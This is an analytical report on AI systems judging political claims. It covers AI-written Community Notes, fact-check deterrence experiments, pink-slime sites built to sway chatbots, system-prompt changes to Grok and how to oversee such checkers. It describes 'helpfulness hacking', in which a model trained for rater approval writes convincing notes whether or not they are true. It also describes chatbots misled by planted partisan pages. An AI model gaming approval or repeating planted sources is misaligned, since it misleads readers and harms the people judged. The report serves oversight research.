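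Approval is better evidence that a note is true when the likely error is political. A note that distorts the facts in one party's favour needs approval from raters on the other side, who have a reason to look for mistakes. But neither side has a special reason to check for a wrong date or a misidentified video, and both would easily approve a note that repeats a false belief they share. The politically balanced crowds that Allen and colleagues recruited came close to matching professional fact-checkers, but they rated accuracy, whereas Community Notes raters judge helpfulness.

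Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes inform people. In a survey, Twitter users who saw notes that the algorithm had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than users who saw only the post. However, the survey didn't measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate, so a persuasive false note on an accurate post would have produced the same result.

Nobody appears to have published an accuracy check of AI notes that raters approved. Li and Bakker, Miller and colleagues, R Street, and De and colleagues all measured how notes were rated or whether they were displayed. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Laprevotte reports that the study found 98% of the notes accurate, while Miller and colleagues report that it found 97% entirely accurate. These results are reassuring about the rating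 system, but people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers, and there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines.

Raters can also tag a note as incorrect. In Li and Bakker's test, they did so in 24.0% of critical ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of critical ratings of human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. These tags record what raters believed, and some raters may not have opened the sources.

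Raters' approval could become an even weaker sign of accuracy as AI writers get better at producing notes that raters like. Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to win approval becomes good at writing convincing notes whether or not they are true. X's Community Writer uses a version of Grok trained on notes that people had found helpful. Another model then filters out drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve.

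Suppose an AI writer submits 1,000 notes, of which 100 are inaccurate, and raters approve 18% of the accurate notes and 6% of the inaccurate ones. X displays 168 notes, of which 6 (3.6%) are inaccurate. If training makes the inaccurate notes as convincing as the accurate ones, X displays 180 notes, of which 18 (10%) are inaccurate. The error rate among displayed notes is now the same as among submitted notes, but the writer has improved by X's measure because the share of its notes displayed has risen from 16.8% to 18%.

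No study shows that this has happened, but some of De and colleagues' results suggest how it could. Suggestions about formatting raised a note's score about as much as challenges to its claims. Including evidence that others could check with a suggestion made no significant difference. The analysis covered only 285 revisions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Developers can test accuracy separately from approval. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of notes on health, had GPT-4.1 check whether each note distorted its sources before judging whether it was helpful. The Community Writer has a narrower check for posts with pictures or video, in which a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the note's sources. Both methods can catch a note that misuses a source, but not one that accurately repeats a source's mistake. Human experts could check a random sample of displayed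 AI notes, which would also show how often the automated checks fail.

### Competition for volunteers' attention

AI can write notes much faster than people can rate them. R Street estimates that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, assuming each rating took a minute and a half. They spent about 6,900 of those hours marking notes as unnecessary. Still, X displayed one AI note for every 304 ratings of AI notes, compared with one human note for every 908 ratings of human notes, so rating AI notes was a more efficient use of volunteers' time.

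The Community Writer saves ratings partly through a program that checks them every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. As a result, the Community Writer used 22% of all ratings in June 2026 while proposing 41% of the notes. However, the program can also delete an accurate note because its first few readers disliked it.

Many notes get too few ratings for a fair evaluation. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. Laprevotte identified 178,783 undecided notes that would reach the 0.40 threshold if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older of these notes, 44% received no further ratings from established volunteers after their first day.

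R Street proposes showing raters notes by writers with good records first. It projects that if raters assessed 7,040 neglected AI notes, X would display about 6,200 of them. This projection is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the notes raters passed over are as good as the ones they chose to rate. The proposal could also discourage new volunteers, because raters would see their notes last. Laprevotte cites research showing that people are far more likely to write another note if X displays their first.

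Laprevotte's own proposal needs no extra ratings. X would display a note once its ratings from both sides were at least as strong as those of several notes it had already displayed. In a test on 857,256 past notes, the rule would have displayed 35,945 that X did not. Volunteers rated these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system displayed. The accuracy of the additional notes is unknown because Laprevotte also used ratings to evaluate them.

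## How the people judged respond, and who controls the judge

A verdict also affects the person who made the claim. A politician who expects a fact-check may take more care with the facts, make vaguer statements or try to influence the checker. A chatbot is in some ways easier to influence than a newspaper, because it relies on whatever pages it finds and follows instructions that its owner can quickly change.

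### Whether fact-checks make politicians more careful

*The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) describes the first field experiment on whether the threat of a fact-check deters politicians. Before the November 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler randomly divided 1,169 state legislators in nine American states into three groups. Legislators in one group received three letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. The letters said that PolitiFact had an affiliate in their state and included two examples of Pants on Fire ratings. Another group received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the third received nothing. The two groups without a warning did not differ significantly, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them.

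| What happened before the election | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rated a statement Half True or worse | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| An article or blog post questioned a claim's accuracy | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warnings seem to have cut criticism of legislators' accuracy by about half, but this result depends on about six people. There were five cases among the roughly 390 warned legislators, and there would have been 11 if they had faced criticism at the same rate as the others. The combined difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided one. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone was not significant on either test.

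Nyhan and Reifler also counted how often legislators were criticized, not how often they made false statements. The warned legislators got about as much press coverage as the others, so the letters probably didn't silence them. But the warned legislators may have made fewer specific claims, a possibility Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge they did not test.

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, did test for this. They collected the statements that Italy's main news agencies reported from 55 members of parliament over 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had made a false statement the week before, and then one of that politician's false statements. Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, published a fact-check of it the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. The researchers also advertised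 each fact-check online around the parliament building so that other politicians would know about the checking.

The ten fact-checked politicians went on to make fewer false statements for up to eight weeks. Their weekly counts fell by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much those counts normally varied. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because a politician who says something false one week will often say fewer false things the next. Politicians who had also made a false statement but were not drawn for fact-checking improved too, though less than half as much on average. The fact-checked politicians improved by about a fifth of a standard deviation more than this group.

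The politicians did not replace their false statements with true ones. They made fewer statements overall, the number of correct ones hardly changed, and a larger share of what remained was impossible to verify. Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that some politicians avoided scrutiny by becoming more ambiguous. Across this experiment, a pilot and an observational study, only 2,257 of 62,918 statements (3.6%) were verifiable, so even a perfect checker could not have ruled on the other 96%. Of the verifiable statements, 448 were false.

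Politicians who had already received a negative fact-check in the previous year responded more strongly to a new one (0.36 of a standard deviation, against 0.22 for the rest). This suggests that they were not simply learning from honest mistakes. Mattozzi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that each new negative fact-check does more damage than the last. The evidence is tentative because there were only ten politicians to split into two groups.

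### What an AI checker might change

People made the verdicts in both experiments. In Italy, software picked out the checkable statements, but Pagella Politica decided which were false. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI system's verdicts deter politicians. The nearest evidence is discouraging. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) studied people on X whose posts had received Community Notes and found no detectable drop in their misleading posts afterwards. Most people on X don't have to face voters, so politicians may respond differently.

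An AI system could check far more statements than reporters can, which should make false statements riskier for politicians. Nyhan and Reifler accept that politicians might care less about fact-checks if they became common, though they expect more checking to make politicians more cautious. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose that every "false" verdict does the same damage to a politician's reputation, and that the checker flags a share *t* of false claims and a share *f* of true ones. Telling the truth instead of a falsehood then reduces the expected damage by only *t* − *f* times that amount. When GPT-5.4 judged PolitiFact's claims, *t* was about 91% and *f* about 34%, a difference of 57 percentage points.

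Under these assumptions, an honest politician facing such a checker would run a 34% risk of a "false" verdict by stating a checkable fact, and no risk by saying something too vague to check. The true claims in PolitiFact's archive seem more doubtful than most true statements, so the risk for ordinary statements should be much lower. But even at a 5% false-alarm rate, a politician who makes 200 accurate, checkable statements a year would get about ten "false" verdicts for an opponent to quote. Italian politicians didn't cut back on correct statements, perhaps because Pagella Politica seldom calls a true statement false. A less accurate checker might make honest politicians vaguer too.

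### Pages written for chatbots to find

Politicians and their supporters can change what the checker reads instead of changing what they say. Russian propagandists tried this early. Sadeghi (2024), of NewsGuard, reported that in about a third of their answers, leading chatbots repeated made-up stories from a network of fake local news sites created by a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the pro-Kremlin Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed more at influencing chatbots than human readers.

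American partisans now do something similar with "pink slime" sites, which are partisan but pose as independent local news outlets. In September 2026 two NewsGuard analysts wrote in Politico magazine that they had asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues covered by 12 such sites. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their finding that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

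Judging from the figures, each chatbot gave 24 answers. ChatGPT cited a pink slime site in 17 of its answers and Grok in seven. The other five chatbots fell between them, and most of the differences among those five could be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts attributed this gap mainly to left-leaning sites publishing much more often.

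A reader could easily miss the problem even after checking the source's name. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives an example from Alaska's Senate race. The Juneau Independent is a local news outlet, while the Alaska Independent is an unrelated site owned by American Independent Media. The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with Republicans. Novaknown also points out that NewsGuard sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources in chatbot answers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it measured.

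NPR found a more blatant case in October. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a supposed local news site that had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), the Beacon was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat, and ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so other chatbot companies can apparently do the same.

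One man used AI to build the Ballot Brief, an election site meant to influence chatbots, according to *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). In tests by The Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first tended to use established voter guides instead, but it often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

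Much of this work is ordinary campaigning. According to the news site NOTUS, two former analytics chiefs from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign have built a tool that records what chatbots tell people about candidates and which sources they use. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* advises campaigns to publish clear pages on particular issues, since chatbots draw on explainers from both parties and news outlets. It isn't dishonest for a candidate to explain a policy on a website, but Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that posing as a news outlet is deceptive, and that the sites should at least disclose their funding or links.

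Sources can also distort a chatbot's answers when nobody intends to deceive. Miyazaki and Hall found that five models from three companies all recommended Japan's Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although there were other left-leaning parties. They trace this to the party's website being unusually open to AI systems, while major Japanese news outlets block them. If reputable publishers block chatbots, partisan pages make up more of what the chatbots can still read.

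### Why the tests of chatbots disagree

Chatbots did much better in a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

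| Test | What the questions were about | What counted against the chatbot | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims then in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Foreign propaganda from the previous seven months | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | Topics that partisan sites had covered | Citing one of those sites | 48% |

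The tests measured different things. An answer that cites the Kalamazoo Beacon may contain nothing false, since the candidate may really have a detailed plan. The harm comes from what the Beacon leaves out about opponents. NewsGuard's analysts chose topics that the partisan sites had covered, which favoured those sites, so the 48% rate doesn't apply to election questions generally. NewsGuard's regular audits include prompts that imitate people who want to spread a falsehood, but the test with NPR did not.

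Results also depend on when a claim is tested. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading and warns that repeating an audit later will produce different answers, because chatbots will have found new fact-checks. Some of the stories in the NPR test were seven months old. The models had also improved since 2025, but the tests can't show how much of the difference that explains.

Perhaps the most important difference is how much reliable material exists. Russian claims about a famous monastery attract reporters and fact-checkers, while a House race in Michigan may attract very few. Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that propagandists exploit such gaps in reliable coverage. Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. An AI checker is therefore easiest to mislead about local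 politicians, whom human fact-checkers also cover least.

NPR ran the same questions through chatbots and ordinary search engines, a comparison that most audits lack. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story, and a chatbot's answer as a complete failure if it didn't challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results failed more often. State-linked sites appeared about as often in AI answers as in search results, so people who went back from chatbots to search engines would still encounter propaganda.

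An answer can also put a warning so late that few people will read it. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected to NPR's scoring, saying that many "failed" answers gave useful context, but a reader who stopped after one paragraph would have learned something false.

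### Who writes the instructions

The owner of a chatbot can influence its verdicts more directly than any campaign can. Developers give a chatbot a system prompt, standing instructions that it reads before each user's question. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without permission, and it began publishing Grok's prompts.

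Musk has also objected to individual verdicts. In June 2025 Grok generated a reply to a user stating that political violence from the right had been more frequent and deadly than violence from the left since 2016. Musk responded that this was false and that he was working on it. In July xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was generating posts that praised Hitler. xAI removed the instruction and apologised, blaming the episode on a faulty code update. That month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question.

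In September 2025, The New York Times measured the effect of the changing prompts by putting the same 41 political questions to different versions of Grok. By mid-July, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. An owner can thus shift a chatbot's politics within weeks, though not very precisely. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used political quizzes to test five mainstream chatbots and two that are more openly political. It found that chatbots had changed little as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the only clear exception.

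An owner can change a chatbot's opinions more easily than its factual verdicts. Grok still rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats' in the data that Renault and colleagues collected up to September 2025. If Musk wanted the opposite result, the prompts did not produce it. But a more careful owner could instruct a chatbot to discount certain news outlets or require stronger evidence for certain claims, and readers would see only a slightly different mix of sources.

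### Neutrality as governments and companies define it

Governments also put pressure on the owners. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that models must not favour. The order applies only to government purchases, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust the models it sells to everyone. Brookings warns that pressure to make chatbots more conservative to please officials would undermine trust in the chatbots.

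That month Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking depends on values, so there is no correct answer for an official to enforce. China goes much further and requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Its control of the media may also affect foreign models. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English.

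AI companies have responded with their own measures of even-handedness. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses pairs of requests that differ only in political side, such as arguing for the Republican or the Democratic approach to health care. A model then grades whether the two answers are equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%), while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias.

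Outsiders don't always get such favourable results. A 2026 Washington Post analysis found that, of the chatbots tested, ChatGPT presented left-leaning arguments most often (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). Both results can be right, because each organisation chose its own questions and definition of bias. OpenAI's figure also covers all ChatGPT answers, most of which aren't about politics.

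A model can be even-handed in these tests and still be a poor fact-checker. It is fair to treat two requests for an argument alike, but a fact-checker should treat true and false claims differently. Suppose two parties each make 100 claims, of which 60 of the first party's and 40 of the second's are false. An accurate checker would rate only those claims false. If its owner wanted 50 "false" verdicts for each party, the checker would have to pass ten false claims from the first party and reject ten true ones from the second.

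A better test would give the model each claim twice, once under a Democrat's name and once under a Republican's, and count how often the verdict changed. Neither company's headline figure measures this.

### What an overseer of people needs

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. They also want institutions to evaluate systems before and after release. Their proposal covers anything an AI system tells people, including verdicts on politicians, where a mistake can harm the politician as well as the reader.

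An overseer should apply a standard that someone else set. Otherwise a company can always redefine a mistake as a correct application of its policy. The people being overseen shouldn't set the standard either, so a governing party is a poor choice to write the rules for judging political claims. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the bodies that enforce truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. A panel of fact-checkers and critics from both parties who agree in advance on sample claims and their labels would be harder to capture, but it would be slow and would probably leave many claims unlabeled.

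People also need to know the overseer's error rates, with false alarms and misses counted separately and broken down by party, language and type of claim. The test used to measure them has to include plenty of ordinary true statements and be repeated whenever the owner changes the model, the search tool or the prompt. Test results for Grok from the start of July 2025, for example, would have been out of date within a week.

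People whose claims are judged need a way to appeal to someone who can correct the verdict. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network, including Pagella Politica, have to maintain an open corrections policy. Someone Grok wrongly contradicts can only argue with it or ask again. A real appeals process would be expensive but possible. If Grok answered every request that used the four phrases Wack and Warren searched for, it would call posts false about 3,100 times a day. If people appealed one in ten of those verdicts and each appeal took half an hour to review, xAI would need about 19 full-time reviewers. The corrections would also have to reach people who saw the original verdicts, which is harder.

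Readers need to be able to spot the mistakes that remain. He and colleagues describe a person who asks a chatbot for a fact-check as hiring an agent whose training, competence and biases are hidden. The person can judge the agent only by its answers, and a wrong answer can look as good as a right one. It would help if the chatbot quoted the sentence that decides the matter, linked to it and named whoever funds the source. In the NewsGuard analysts' test, one answer in 168 gave any such warning.

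The people being judged should not be able to choose the evidence. No checker can exclude all the evidence that comes from them, since a senator's voting record and an incumbent government's statistics are often the best available. But a checker can refuse to count a candidate's anonymous website as independent confirmation, and it can trace ten articles back to a single press release. The checker's owners will have to keep updating these defences, because campaigns can watch which pages it accepts and copy them.

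Someone also has to be accountable for the verdicts. xAI published its prompts, which let outsiders see which instruction had changed and test its effect. But published prompts don't show how a company trained its model or what its search tool leaves out. An accountable owner would keep a public record of changes that affect political answers, let independent auditors test the system people actually use, and face some penalty for concealing a change.

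Human fact-checkers don't meet all of these conditions either. PolitiFact writes its own rating scale, and nobody knows its error rate. Newspapers have owners with political views. The conditions matter more for an AI system because it issues many more verdicts and one change to its instructions can alter all of them at once.

### Whether to delegate verdicts

The best argument for letting AI systems judge claims is that reporters and volunteers check so few posts that the alternative is usually no verdict at all. In experiments, verdicts from recent systems have also made people's beliefs more accurate. Outsiders can test an AI system in ways no journalist could tolerate, such as submitting the same claim a thousand times with different speakers' names. This would reveal a bias that might take years to establish from a newspaper's archive. Evans and colleagues see the ability to run such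 tests as a reason to hold AI systems to more precise standards of truthfulness than people.

One argument against delegating political judgments to AI is that it concentrates power. Thousands of reporters and editors make different mistakes, and a politician who distrusts one newspaper can turn to another. If most people ask the same few chatbots, a single company can change what they all hear. Using several chatbots helps less than it seems to, because their errors overlap. Chatbots may also take readers and income away from the reporters they rely on.

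Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can still approximate neutrality, for instance by presenting several reasonable views or disclosing a system's biases. These methods work for questions about values, but a fact-checker that presents both sides of a settled factual question isn't doing its job. In practice, employees of the company that owns the chatbot decide which questions are settled.

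How many of the conditions above should be met depends on how the verdict is used. If a reader asks a chatbot about a post and can look at the evidence, a wrong answer does limited harm, and a reader who waited for an institution that met every condition would have no help in the meantime. A platform that hides posts or reduces a politician's audience because of an AI verdict should have to meet all the conditions first, because the AI's errors harm the speaker, who never agreed to rely on it.

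A middle option is for a platform to divide the work as the Italian researchers did, with software finding the statements worth checking and people deciding which are false. The people would have to see the evidence before the software's assessment. Otherwise they may approve whatever it suggests, as many participants did in the experiments on AI explanations, and the platform would be leaving the verdict to software without admitting it.
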